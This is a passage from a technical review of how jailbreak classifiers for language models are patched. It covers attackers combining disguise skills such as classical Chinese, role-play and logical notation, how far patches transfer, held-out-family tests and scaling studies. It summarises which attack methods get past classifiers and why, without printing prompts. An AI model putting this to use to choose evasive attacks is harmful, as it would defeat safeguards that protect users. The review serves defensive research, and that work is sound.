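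An even spread is certainly the best choice when each combination also gives out as much transfer as it receives, but it can be a poor choice otherwise. Wu and colleagues put an upper limit on every column sum to exclude a defence that covers everything after a single patch, but this limits only what each combination receives. Suppose that each unit of effort on one particular pair adds 3.2 to the accuracy on that pair and 2.2 to the accuracy on every other pair, while a unit of effort on any other pair adds 1 to its own accuracy and nothing elsewhere. Every column still sums to 3.2, yet the defender could stop every attack with less than half a unit of effort on the first pair. A realistic version of the model would also need to limit how much a single patch can give out.

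Transfer may also increase with the number of combinations, because each one shares skills with more of the others in a larger set. A pair drawn from ten skills shares a skill with 16 other pairs. If training on a pair had 13.75% of its direct effect on each of those 16, the column sum would be 1 + 16 × 0.1375 = 3.2. The percentage is invented, but it can be used to compare two ways transfer might work for triples.

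Transfer may reach only combinations that differ in a single skill, again at 13.75%, in which case each triple receives transfer from 21 others. Or it may be proportional to the share of skills in common, at 27.5% times that share. Pairs with one skill in common would still receive 13.75% from each other. A triple would receive 18.3% from each of the 21 others that share two of its skills and 9.2% from each of the 63 that share one.

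| Transfer between combinations | Column sum for triples | Successful attacks with pairs | Successful attacks with triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 78% | 92% |
| Column sum fixed at 3.2 | 3.2 | 29% | 73% |
| Only between combinations that differ in one skill | 3.9 | 29% | 68% |
| In proportion to the share of skills in common | 10.6 | 29% | 11% |

The last three rows describe defenders who do equally well against pairs but very differently against triples. In the last row, attackers do worse with triples than with pairs, although there are almost three times as many triples. The column sum in that row grows almost in proportion to N. With n skills, two combinations have on average k/n of their skills in common, so the column sum is roughly 0.275 × N × k/n. Multiplying by c/N to get the accuracy cancels N and leaves roughly 0.275 × ck/n. The defender's difficulty then depends on the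 number of skills, which grows much more slowly than the number of combinations.

Whether targeted retraining can keep up therefore depends on how large transfer is and whether it grows with N. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new attacks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones and that training on varied combinations helps against unseen attacks, which gives reason to expect a lot of transfer. Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evaluation Game* that fine-tuning language models on attacks helped mainly with similar prompts, which is less encouraging.

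Wang and colleagues also analyse a different game, in which an evaluator looks for inputs that get past a model and a trainer responds with further training. In the simplest version, the inputs lie on a circle and each round of training protects an area around the inputs used. If that area is smaller than a critical size, the evaluator can keep finding misses at a constant rate for many rounds. The outcome can be very different in other settings. As in the game of Wu and colleagues, the same defender can look hopeless or effective depending on how much each patch covers.

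### Patches that add up over time

The defender in the game has one fixed budget, but Sangfor adds a patch every few days and keeps the training data from earlier patches, so its protection can grow. At seven patches a month, it would take about 17 months to patch 120 triples one by one, and more than 13 years to patch 1,140. A larger number of combinations therefore delays Sangfor's coverage rather than permanently limiting it.

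*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a process in which each round of testing finds some of the attacks that still work, and the defender permanently repairs them. Suppose there are N attacks, and each round finds any given unrepaired attack with probability at least ε. The chance that some attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, however large N is.

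The time needed to find and repair every triple depends heavily on how well repairs transfer. If each round tests one of 120 triples at random and a repair covers only that triple, the process takes about 644 rounds on average, because late rounds mostly test triples that the defender has already repaired. If the triples instead fall into ten groups of 12, and repairing one triple protects its whole group, the average falls to about 29 rounds. It would still be about 29 with a thousand triples in each group, as long as testing found every group equally often. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, in general, the time needed depends on the number of groups and how easy each one is to find.

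Much depends on whether the repairs last. Sangfor's published results are encouraging, since the score on classical Chinese hardly changed over the next five patches. But five patches is a short record, and a classifier of fixed size might not be able to hold hundreds. Attackers can also invent new skills. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can eventually repair each attack and still have some attack open at every moment.

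Their model also includes the cost of finding an attack, which is zero in the game of Wu and colleagues. The defender spends its budget on finding flaws before attackers do and on quickly repairing those that attackers find first. Attackers stop searching when the defender's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair is high enough. The required level rises with the value of a working attack and the attacker's skill at searching, and falls with the cost of the search. A defender could therefore discourage attacks by repairing flaws faster, without first covering every combination.

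### How many skills an attacker should combine

So far, a request that gets through has counted as a full success however many skills it uses. In a more realistic version of their game, Wu and colleagues let the answer become less useful as the attacker adds skills. They multiply the success rate by a factor g(k), which starts at 1 with no disguise and eventually falls to zero:

value of the attack = g(k) × (1 − a(i,s))

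The value can't exceed g(k), so beyond some number of skills it falls below what the attacker could have achieved with fewer. The best number of skills is therefore finite. The next table continues the example without transfer and compares an answer that keeps 80% of its usefulness for every added skill with one that keeps 90%.

| Skills per request | Attacks that succeed | Value if each skill keeps 80% | Value if each skill keeps 90% |
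|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.57 |

The attacker does best with pairs in the first case and triples in the second. Transfer can also change the best number of skills to combine. With a column sum of 3.2 and answers that keep 80% of their usefulness per skill, the value is 0.18 for pairs and 0.38 for triples. An attacker who would use pairs against a defender without transfer therefore does better with triples, unless transfer also grows with the number of combinations.

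Wu and colleagues infer that defenders should concentrate on moderately complex combinations. This is reasonable advice, but their proof doesn't establish how many skills count as moderate. It allows usefulness to fall arbitrarily slowly, so the best number could be very large. With only ten skills available, the best number can't exceed ten, even without the extra assumption that usefulness falls. To find the best number, a defender would have to measure how quickly usefulness falls. Cunningham and colleagues' tests on Claude Opus 4 measured the loss of usefulness under two attacks, but they don't show how usefulness changes as the number of skills rises.

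*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5% to 14% of ordered pairs of disguises, depending on the model, worked better than either disguise alone, so counting combinations overstates the threat. But an attacker needs only one such pair, so the few that exist can still matter a great deal.

### What a larger budget buys

Wu and colleagues also claim that increasing the budget brings diminishing returns, but they prove only that returns never increase. The defender's best possible result is a concave function of the budget, so each additional unit of effort helps at most as much as the one before. In their game without transfer, the success rate falls linearly as the budget grows. With one intent and 45 pairs, each of the 45 units reduces it by 2.2 percentage points.

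Returns fall once the defender has fully covered the most likely intent and moves on to the next. For the book club's two secrets, each of the first 45 units would reduce attacks by 1.6 points and each of the next 45 by 0.7 points. But Wu and colleagues exclude that case from the basic game by assuming c is no larger than N.

The proof also measures the defender's success by a weighted sum of the accuracies on all combinations, whereas the rest of the game depends on the lowest accuracy for each intent. This problem is easier to fix. Replacing the sum with those minimums would still give a concave function, so the weaker conclusion that returns never increase would hold.

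That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that accuracy rises in proportion to training effort. If a classifier needed to see several combinations before it learned to recognise the intent behind all of them, the early patches would achieve little and a later one would achieve a lot, so the defender would see increasing returns for a while. Safety spending might still eventually reach a plateau in real systems, but that claim would need evidence from actual training runs.

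### The simulation and a rough empirical check

Wu and colleagues simulated the game without transfer, using six intents, 30 combinations and a budget of 10. At each of 12,000 steps, the attacker chose the weakest combinations and the defender shifted a little effort towards them. The success rate settled at the value given by the formula. By the end, the defender had put almost all of its budget into the most likely intent, divided evenly among that intent's combinations. Further runs with 10 to 80 combinations also matched the formula.

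The simulation is a useful check on the mathematics because it shows that a defender can reach the optimum by small adjustments from a random start. It provides no evidence about classifiers, because it contains no text or trained model and calculates accuracy directly from effort with the same equation as the theory.

A separate experiment with real models gives a rough idea of how quickly attacks improve with more combinations. Wu and colleagues tested disguised requests against GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with a filter on its inputs and outputs. They counted an attack as successful if it got past the filter and the answer was at least slightly helpful. The success rate was 20% with two skills to choose from, 31% with five and 45% with ten. It reached 50% when each request combined two skills.

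The share of attacks stopped fell, as the theory predicts, but much less than it would under the formula without transfer. Under that formula, with a fixed budget and one intent, the share should fall in inverse proportion to N, from 80% with two skills to 16% with ten and below 4% with 45 pairs. The actual share was 55% with ten skills and 50% with 45 pairs.

This is an imperfect test of the formula because the filter hadn't divided a fixed budget among these combinations, some of the failed attacks got past it but produced useless answers, and the attackers chose combinations without seeing the filter's decisions. Still, the small gain from single skills to pairs is hard to reconcile with a defence that weakens in proportion to the number of combinations. Probably either some protection carries over between combinations or many of the pairs are poor disguises.

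### What counts as effort

Wu and colleagues list several things that the budget could stand for, including training data, computing power, response time and the loss of usefulness from stricter safety measures, but the model doesn't connect it to a number of training examples or the size of a classifier. A company pays for training data once and can reuse it, while a larger classifier costs more every time it checks a request. Buying more data also doesn't remove the limited capacity of a small model. A budget of 10 and the 92% success rate for triples therefore have no fixed meaning outside the model.

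One SESG patch doesn't quite correspond to one unit of effort in the model, though that is the most natural conversion. The training examples for each new disguise cover ten categories of harm, but in the model, effort on one intent never helps with another, because T transfers accuracy only between skill combinations with the same intent. If learning to read classical Chinese helps a classifier recognise both fraud and explosives, the model counts the same work several times and makes the defender look weaker than it is.

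The model also lets the defender direct effort at an intent, although a classifier receives only the text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in a more realistic version of the game, where the defender gets a noisy signal of the intent that becomes less informative as the attacker adds skills. But none of their proofs uses this assumption. If it is right, each patch might use more of the budget for triples than for pairs, and the formula would then be too favourable to the defender.

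The model also omits false alarms, except as something the budget might include. In the model, lowering the classifier's threshold would appear to increase accuracy on all combinations at once with no drawback, although in practice it would flag more harmless users. In an August 2026 interview for Smith (2026), in *Player One*, Wu listed false alarms, computing cost and how a defence carries over to related skills among the things still to study.

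## How far a patch carries over to attacks it was not trained on

The outcome of Wu and colleagues' game depends on how well a patch transfers to attacks it was not trained on, which researchers have measured for attacks with varying similarity to the training data. Transfer is large for modified versions of a known attack. It has been small between different threats in SESG, Sangfor's system for updating its classifier. Detection often stays high when researchers leave a whole type of attack out of training, but the missing type usually has a lot in common with those that remain.

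### Changed versions of a known attack

Some defences for language models have failed within hours of release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers expect such failures and focus on blocking each new kind of attack soon after they first see it. Their experiments predate SESG and use older models, but they directly test how well retraining works when attackers change their methods.

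The researchers chose six attack strategies. In one, the attacker escalates gradually over several messages. Others put the request into code or hide it inside another task, such as completing a table. The defender sees as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then summarises how the example works and makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks with other harmful goals.

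Peng and colleagues trained Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta, on these attacks and an equal number of harmless requests from WildChat. They then reset its threshold so that, on the training data, the system refused the same share of harmless requests as before. They tested the retrained classifier in front of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% of its earlier level on the trained versions of the strategies and 93.6% on changed versions. The harmful goals in both tests differed from those in the observed examples, so the classifier had not just memorised particular requests.

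Most of this protection depended on the generated examples. When the researchers trained only on repeated copies of the one observed example of each strategy, 12% of attacks succeeded across the two tests. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, about 1.3% did. Which model wrote the examples mattered less. Replacing the weakest model they tried with the strongest reduced the success rate by about 40%, but among the models in between, a stronger one didn't always lower it further.

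A simpler defence shows why testing on changed versions of attacks is necessary. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that match the observed attacks, and blocked any request that matched one. With one example per strategy, this cut the success of the attack versions used in training more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on changed versions than the retrained classifier did. A defender who tested only on the versions used in training could have considered both methods good enough.

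Peng and colleagues call the changed versions "out-of-distribution", a general term for data unlike the training data. The term can suggest a broader test than they ran, because every changed version belonged to one of the six strategies in the training data. For encoded requests, for example, the training data contained two encodings and the test used a third. The 93.6% is therefore a result for unseen variants of those strategies. The researchers never left a strategy out of the training data, so they have no result for unseen families.

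Two of the changed versions are close to new combinations of familiar skills. In one, the attacker adds misspellings and translated words to a strategy that lacked them in training, though another strategy in the training data used both. In the other, the attacker escalates gradually and encodes each message, and the training data included requests in other encodings. The remaining changes are simpler, such as a longer version of the same attack. The high average is some evidence that training on separate skills helps against their combination, but it doesn't show how much because it also includes the simpler changes.

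The check on harmless requests was less demanding. The researchers measured refusals on ordinary requests from WildChat, the same collection that supplied the harmless training examples. They note that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so the low refusal rate may partly come from learning what those requests look like. Like the AdaptiveGuard tests, this check included no harmless requests disguised the way the attacks were.

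The researchers also chose the changed versions of the attacks in advance, when they designed the benchmark. An attacker who kept making changes until one worked would be harder to stop. Even a patch that carries over perfectly comes only after the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise successful attacks after the model has answered, and they warn that rapid response may not be enough on its own if a single harmful answer can do great damage.

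### Published attacks that use the same disguise

SESG also tests a classifier on unseen variants, this time one in commercial use. Ming and colleagues tested it on their three disguises, using about 500 harmful requests from a published attack for each.

The researchers give F1 scores, but these test sets contain no harmless requests, so no false alarms are possible and the score depends only on misses. If F is the F1 score divided by 100, the miss rate is

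miss rate = (2 − 2F) / (2 − F)

An F1 score of 94.03, for example, means the classifier missed about 11% of the attacks. Converting the other scores in the same way gives the following miss rates.

| Published attack | Original classifier | Just before the patch for its disguise | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 40% | 40% | 11% |
| Role-play | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Logical notation | 44% | 37% | 14% |

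Each patch removed between about 60% and 80% of the remaining misses, so the classifier had learned something about each disguise beyond the examples SESG wrote. The reductions are smaller than in *Rapid Response*, but the two results aren't directly comparable because *Rapid Response* counted attacks that produced a harmful answer, while a miss here is a request that got past the classifier.

After its patch, the classifier still missed one in seven of the attacks in logical notation. Its F1 score on mathematical notation in Sangfor's own traffic was 97.00 at the time, so a defender looking only at that test would have expected fewer misses. The published attacks may also be somewhat closer to the training data than they seem, because Sangfor's staff find disguises partly through research preprints and could have drawn on the same papers when they wrote their descriptions.

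### From one threat to another

Ming and colleagues tested every version of the classifier on all six threats, including those that didn't yet have a patch. The scores therefore show how much earlier patches for other threats improved the classifier on each threat. Classical Chinese was patched first, so this comparison is possible only for the other five. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical classifier that blocks every request in the test set.

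| Threat | Earlier patches | Original F1 score | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False territorial claims | 1 | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 69.4 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 2 | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 82.1 |
| Gambling | 3 | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 64.2 |
| Role-play | 4 | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 79.7 |
| Mathematical notation | 5 | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 62.4 |

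For each of the five threats, patches aimed at other threats produced between 4% and 27% of the total improvement. The score on mathematical notation rose by less than 11 points over five rounds aimed at other threats, then by 28 points in the round that targeted it. The gambling score rose by less than 8 points over three rounds aimed at other threats, then by almost 39 points in the round that targeted gambling.

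On average, a patch for one threat raised another threat's score by 4% to 15% as much as that other threat's own patch did. These percentages are a rough real-world counterpart to the entries in the transfer matrix. In four of the five cases they are no more than about 8%, compared with the 13.75% assumed earlier for pairs of skills that share one skill. The lower figures are unsurprising because these threats are less alike. For example, spotting a false claim about a border has little in common with recognising a betting guide.

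The comparisons between disguises are more relevant to attackers who combine skills, but there are only three. After the patch for classical Chinese, the score on role-play rose from 84.13 to 86.82 and the score on mathematical notation fell from 57.95 to 57.40. After the patch for role-play, the score on mathematical notation rose from 66.61 to 68.67. None of these changes is large. Before mathematical notation had its own patch, its score rose most in the round for false territorial claims, from 57.40 to 62.85, although the two have no obvious connection.

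Some of these changes may be noise. SESG retrains from the base model in every round, so two versions can differ by chance even on a threat that the new data don't affect. The gambling score fell from 58.05 to 55.46 in the second round and rose to 59.97 in the third, although neither round was about gambling. The miss rate on the published attack in logical notation rose from 36% to 45% between the first and second rounds.

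Scores on threats that already had a patch were much steadier, never moving by more than 1.2 points between rounds. Scores on unfamiliar threats probably vary more because many of those examples fall near the classifier's decision threshold, where a small change in training can change how they are classified.

Ming and colleagues could have estimated the noise by training each version several times on the same data. They repeated all six rounds on three other base models but give only the first and last scores for each, so we can tell that the full series of patches works on those models, but not whether the small gains before each patch recur. The jumps of 11 to 74 points in a threat's own round are too large to be explained by noise of this size.

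A classifier's F1 score can also rise because it blocks more requests, without recognizing attacks any better. The test set for mathematical notation has 413 harmful and 497 harmless requests, so blocking everything would score 62.4, more than the original classifier scored. Part of the rise to 68.67 could therefore have come from blocking more requests of both kinds. After three rounds, the gambling score was still below the score for blocking everything. The F1 scores may overstate how far the patches carry over, but checking this would require separate miss and false alarm rates for each version, and Ming and colleagues give only F1 scores for most of these steps.

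### When a patch weakens other protection

Training on one threat can also reduce protection against another. In SESG's role-play round, the reinforcement-learning stage raised the scores on all five threats in the training data but lowered the score on mathematical notation from 73.19 to 68.67. The training data did not yet include mathematical notation.

One explanation is that the extra training made the classifier rely more on features of the known threats. But the first round also included this stage, and the score on dangerous safety advice, still without a patch, rose from 69.35 to 71.29. With one change in each direction and a lot of noise, it isn't clear that the stage usually harms protection against unfamiliar threats.

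SESG's release rule wouldn't catch such a loss, because it checks only threats already in the training data. A defender could keep one known attack out of training and use it to monitor protection against unfamiliar attacks, but the classifier would then be weaker against that attack.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in detectors that use a guarded model's internal state. Some of these detectors compare each request with a set of harmful and harmless examples. The researchers replaced some of the harmful examples with ones built like a particular attack, keeping the set the same size. They report that improving detection of one attack family can reduce detection of others.

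This would be a negative entry in a transfer matrix. The fixed size of the collection may be part of the cause, since every example added replaces another. SESG avoids that problem by keeping its old examples when it adds new ones. A defender who swaps old training data for new would be more exposed to it.

### Leaving out a whole type of attack

The SESG scores show how protection changed as one company worked through its list of threats. Other researchers have deliberately left one type of attack out of the training data and then tested on it. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did this with BERT, a small and fairly old language model. They trained it to tell ordinary prompts from jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. They used roughly 1,500 jailbreak prompts and 13,700 ordinary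 ones, all in English.

The classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when its training data included every type. The researchers then held out each of the five most common types from training, one at a time.

| Type left out of training | Miss rate on that type |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 0% |
| Invoking special access rights | 0% |
| Simulating a model without restrictions | 4% |
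| Appealing to ethics | 8% |

These rates are very low for attacks the classifier had supposedly never seen. However, three of the types (superior model, special access and simulation) belong to one group, in which the prompt asks the model to act as if it had extra freedom or authority. Whenever the researchers left out one of the three, the other two stayed in the training data, and Hawkins and colleagues say these related types helped. The highest miss rate was for appeals to ethics, which they consider the most distinct type.

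Some prompts of a held-out type probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label. The researchers labelled a few hundred prompts by hand and trained other classifiers to label the rest, with an accuracy of just over 80%. The problem could be especially serious for appeals to ethics, which seem to provide the hardest test, because the researchers hand-labelled only ten of them.

A prompt could also belong to several types at once. If a prompt both assigned a character and appealed to ethics, a classifier could recognise it by the character alone, even if its training data contained no appeals to ethics. This helps a defender facing combinations when the classifier is familiar with at least one of the skills. It also means that a low miss rate on a held-out skill doesn't show that the classifier can recognise that skill on its own.

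Hawkins and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts often mentioned OpenAI, ethics, guidelines or even the word "jailbreak". Many jailbreaks of that period openly discussed the rules they were trying to get around. A classifier can learn to recognise such talk and then catch new types of attack that contain it. Recognising it would not help against a Welsh fable about the end of a novel, which mentions neither rules nor AI companies. The study also left out attacks that rely on languages other than English.

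The choice of test examples helps explain why these results look so much better than the SESG scores. Ming and colleagues built their test sets around requests that the classifier in use had got wrong. An attack that an earlier patch already stopped would not have been listed as a new threat, so the SESG scores leave out some successful transfer. They are a better guide to the attacks that remain after a defender has stopped the easy ones. Hawkins and colleagues used a general collection of jailbreaks, whether or not these were hard to detect, so their results better reflect the jailbreaks in common use at the time.

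### Whether the held-out families are really different

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports the most impressive result of this kind. Its detector, AdvGuard, had the 99.98% detection rate on held-out attack families mentioned in the first section. The detector may have treated these families as similar, both because they shared a goal and because of how it works.

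AdvGuard compares each query with the user's earlier queries in the same session and links it to the most similar one if the two are similar enough. A user who keeps rephrasing a question creates a growing group of linked queries. The classifier in the held-out test receives the pattern of links in such a group and the strength of each link, but not the words of the queries.

The four attack methods produce their queries differently, through paraphrasing, automated optimisation, random changes and a language model trained to attack. A person reading the queries might sort them into four distinct families. But an attacker using any of these methods sends many related queries in search of one that works, and the classifier looks for this shared pattern of repetition.

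The detector is still useful against such attacks, and it shows that a defender can get a lot of transfer by choosing a signal that many attacks share, even when their wording differs. On its own, the part of the system that reads each query separately caught 69% of attacks hidden among ordinary conversations. Adding the analysis of links raised this to 100%.

The signal is available only when an attacker makes many similar attempts. The classifier waits until a group contains 30 queries, so it would not catch a single Welsh fable. The researchers acknowledge that short sessions, varied wording or several accounts could defeat the analysis. Honest users also rephrase their questions, so the system may flag them by mistake. Its false alarm rate was zero in the held-out test but 3.4% in another test that mixed the four kinds of attack into WildChat conversations.

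Researchers therefore need to judge how families differ by what the classifier can detect, not only by how people name the methods. One way would be to build a transfer matrix by training a classifier on each family alone and testing it on every other family. If training on either of two families gave nearly full protection against both, they would count as a single family for that classifier. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the number of groups left after such merging also determines how long repairs take.

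Such a test would measure how much training on one attack family helps with all the others, which is what a defender releasing a first patch needs to know. Leaving out one family at a time can't show this. When researchers leave out one family of four, the classifier learns from the other three, so the result measures how much several families help with one. A classifier could do well on that usual test and still give poor protection after the first patch.

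### Why one attack family is not enough for a test

Even without retraining, a classifier can look excellent against one attack family and poor against another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested several safeguards on Vicuna, an older open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a widely used kind of classifier with 8 billion weights. They ran each of two automated attacks three times on 100 harmful requests, for 300 attempts per attack.

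The first attack recombines ready-made sentences around the request, and it tried a median of 720 candidates per request. The second attack uses a language model that rewrites its own prompt after seeing the guarded model's reply, and it tried a median of 24.

| | Recombined sentences | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts without safeguards | 222 of 300 (74%) | 67 of 300 (22%) |
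| Successful attempts with the classifier | 9 of 300 (3%) | 58 of 300 (19%) |
| Reduction | 96% | 13% |

The classifier seems to solve the problem for the first attack, but it stopped very little of the second that would otherwise have worked. The 13% may be somewhat too low, because the attackers could search further when the classifier was present. Still, the second attack did better against the classifier than the first did, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, so more searching can't explain its advantage. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the classifier recognised the recombined sentences as typical of an attack, while the language model produced wording that seemed harmless.

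Another safeguard in the study, a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, had an even more extreme result. It stopped every prompt that ended in an odd string of characters but none of the fluent prompts from the first attack, so testing it on only one of these attacks would have been misleading.

If a defender generates the training and test examples with the same attack method, a low miss rate after the patch may mean only that the classifier has learned to recognise that method's output. The SESG tests on published attacks are less prone to this problem because the attacks came from other researchers. But there was only one published attack for each disguise, and the miss rate could have been very different for another attack using the same disguise.

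A defender therefore needs the miss rate for each attack family at the same false alarm rate, including families left out of training. A test that omits a family can miss many successful attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, at least one of the two attacks got past the classifier and produced a harmful answer in 64 of the 300 paired attempts. A test with only the first attack would have found 9 of them.

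## Limits set by model size, false alarms and forgetting

A patched classifier may still miss an attack because it is too small, or because it has too few examples, too little time or too strict a limit on false alarms. Each of these limits needs a different remedy, but the single budget in Wu and colleagues' game doesn't separate them. A larger model takes longer to check every request, and it won't help much if the classifier hasn't been trained on the right examples.

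### Four limits and how to tell them apart

| What is too small | How it shows in measurements | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the model's weights) | Mistakes remain even on the training examples | A larger model |
| Amount of training data | Few mistakes on the training examples, many on new ones | More examples of what the classifier misses |
| Time per request | A slower classifier gets the same requests right | Faster checks, or slow checks on fewer requests |
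| Allowance for false alarms | Misses fall sharply when the operator lowers the threshold | Better separated scores, or more tolerance for false alarms |

These signs can mislead because a model can memorise its training examples and still be too small to learn the rule behind them. It is safer to train models of two sizes on the same data, repeat this with different amounts of data, and see whether a larger model or more data reduces the errors.

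A limit on time can come from how a classifier works as well as from its size. According to Ming and colleagues, Sangfor's classifier gives its verdict as its first token and then writes its reasons. The reasons help staff who read the alert, but they come too late to improve the verdict.

### What image recognition suggests about size

The main early evidence that robust classifiers need more parameters is from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied attackers who slightly change the brightness of each pixel. They used adversarial training, which means training on inputs chosen because the current model gets them wrong. Their goal was to find the weights θ that solve

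min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change from the allowed set S, and L the size of the model's error. The attacker picks the worst change and the defender picks the weights that do best against it. For a text classifier, S would be the set of disguises available for a request.

A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through small squares drawn around them. Keeping every square on the correct side can require a much more winding boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a network that reads handwritten digits. The smallest networks could learn to read ordinary digits, but when trained against a strong attack, they gave every image the same label. Larger networks fitted the attacked images increasingly well, as one would expect if the number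 of parameters were the limit.

A network trained on a weaker attack instead failed because it learned to recognise that attack's narrow range of changes and had no resistance to the stronger one. The benefit of using a larger network can also depend on the attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted one type of attack better but remained vulnerable to another.

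Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can resist several kinds of attack. They analysed artificial data with one strong clue to the correct label and many weak ones. One attack slightly changes every clue, which overwhelms the weak ones but leaves the strong one intact. The other reverses the strong clue with a single large change. They proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. More parameters wouldn't help, because the attacks remove the information a classifier needs.

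This problem probably affects text classifiers less. The guarded model has to be able to understand a disguised request, so the text must still contain some evidence of its intent. The problem could still arise when the same words fit both a harmless and a harmful purpose.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on two real attacks, one that makes small pixel changes and one that slightly rotates and shifts the image. The table gives accuracy under attack. The first column is the best accuracy one network could be expected to achieve if learning both defences did not weaken either one.

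| Images | No cost from learning both | One network trained on both | Same network, both attacks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Small colour photographs | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

In the middle column, the attacker uses whichever attack works better on each image. In the last column, the attacker applies weakened versions of both attacks at once, as an attacker on a chatbot might combine two skills. Training on each attack separately left the model very vulnerable to this combination.

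The networks for colour photographs made no mistakes on their training images, so they had enough parameters to fit the data. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised these images because they failed to learn features that withstand both attacks. Rotating a photograph leaves black pixels at its edges, so the networks could have learned a simple rule that sends rotated images to one specialised network and the rest to another, but they didn't.

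### A theorem about size and smoothness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a mathematical reason why robustness might require size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a low constant is smooth, so a small change to an input can't greatly change its score. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that

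Lipschitz constant ≥ (a constant) × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions of each input, and p the number of parameters. The labels contain random noise with variance σ², and the model's average squared error on the training data is below that variance by ε.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the model's output must change smoothly with its parameters, which must not be extremely large. Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them, or be a mixture of groups that each satisfy it. Third, the labels must be noisy, since otherwise a simple smooth rule might fit them perfectly.

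The proof uses the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most inputs, so its chance of matching n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the bound. A model therefore needs about nd parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, while n are enough if smoothness doesn't matter.

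Sangfor's original training set had about 200,000 records, and each patch adds roughly 2,500 more. Patching all 120 three-skill combinations of ten skills would increase the training set to about 500,000 records and raise the bound by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. Keeping the bound unchanged would take 2.5 times as many parameters, or about 4.3 billion instead of 1.7 billion. The theorem therefore suggests that the model size needed to keep the bound constant grows in proportion to the training data.

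The bound doesn't establish whether 1.7 billion parameters are too few now. That depends on the text's effective number of dimensions, which could be far lower than its length suggests. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the bound with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, so the guaranteed minimum can be very low. The bound also applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, and a developer can stop training before that happens. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real image classifiers "highly speculative".

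### Scaling results for language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested directly on text how model size affects robustness. They turned language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether an answer is harmless. The attacks added a string of tokens to the text to reverse the classifier's verdict.

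Before adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the success rate of attacks fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, the rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, using new attacks on the current version each time. Five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power. A small model could therefore learn to resist the attack used in training if the defender could supply enough examples.

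Size made more difference when the researchers changed the attack. They trained the classifiers on attacks with the string at the end, then moved it to a point 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably protected. This suggests that a patch protects larger models better against unseen variants, but only if the variants aren't too different from the attacks used in training.

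For a model of any fixed size, when defenders doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, attackers could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. Attackers therefore gain if both sides double their computing power. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually disappear if the trend continues. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger guarded models took more resources to attack but weren't correspondingly more robust.

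The best recent attempt to separate size from data concerns probes, the small classifiers that read a guarded model's internal state. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models, with between 32 and a million labelled examples. They define the error E as the chance that a probe scores a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one family of models and a task of spotting false statements, they fitted

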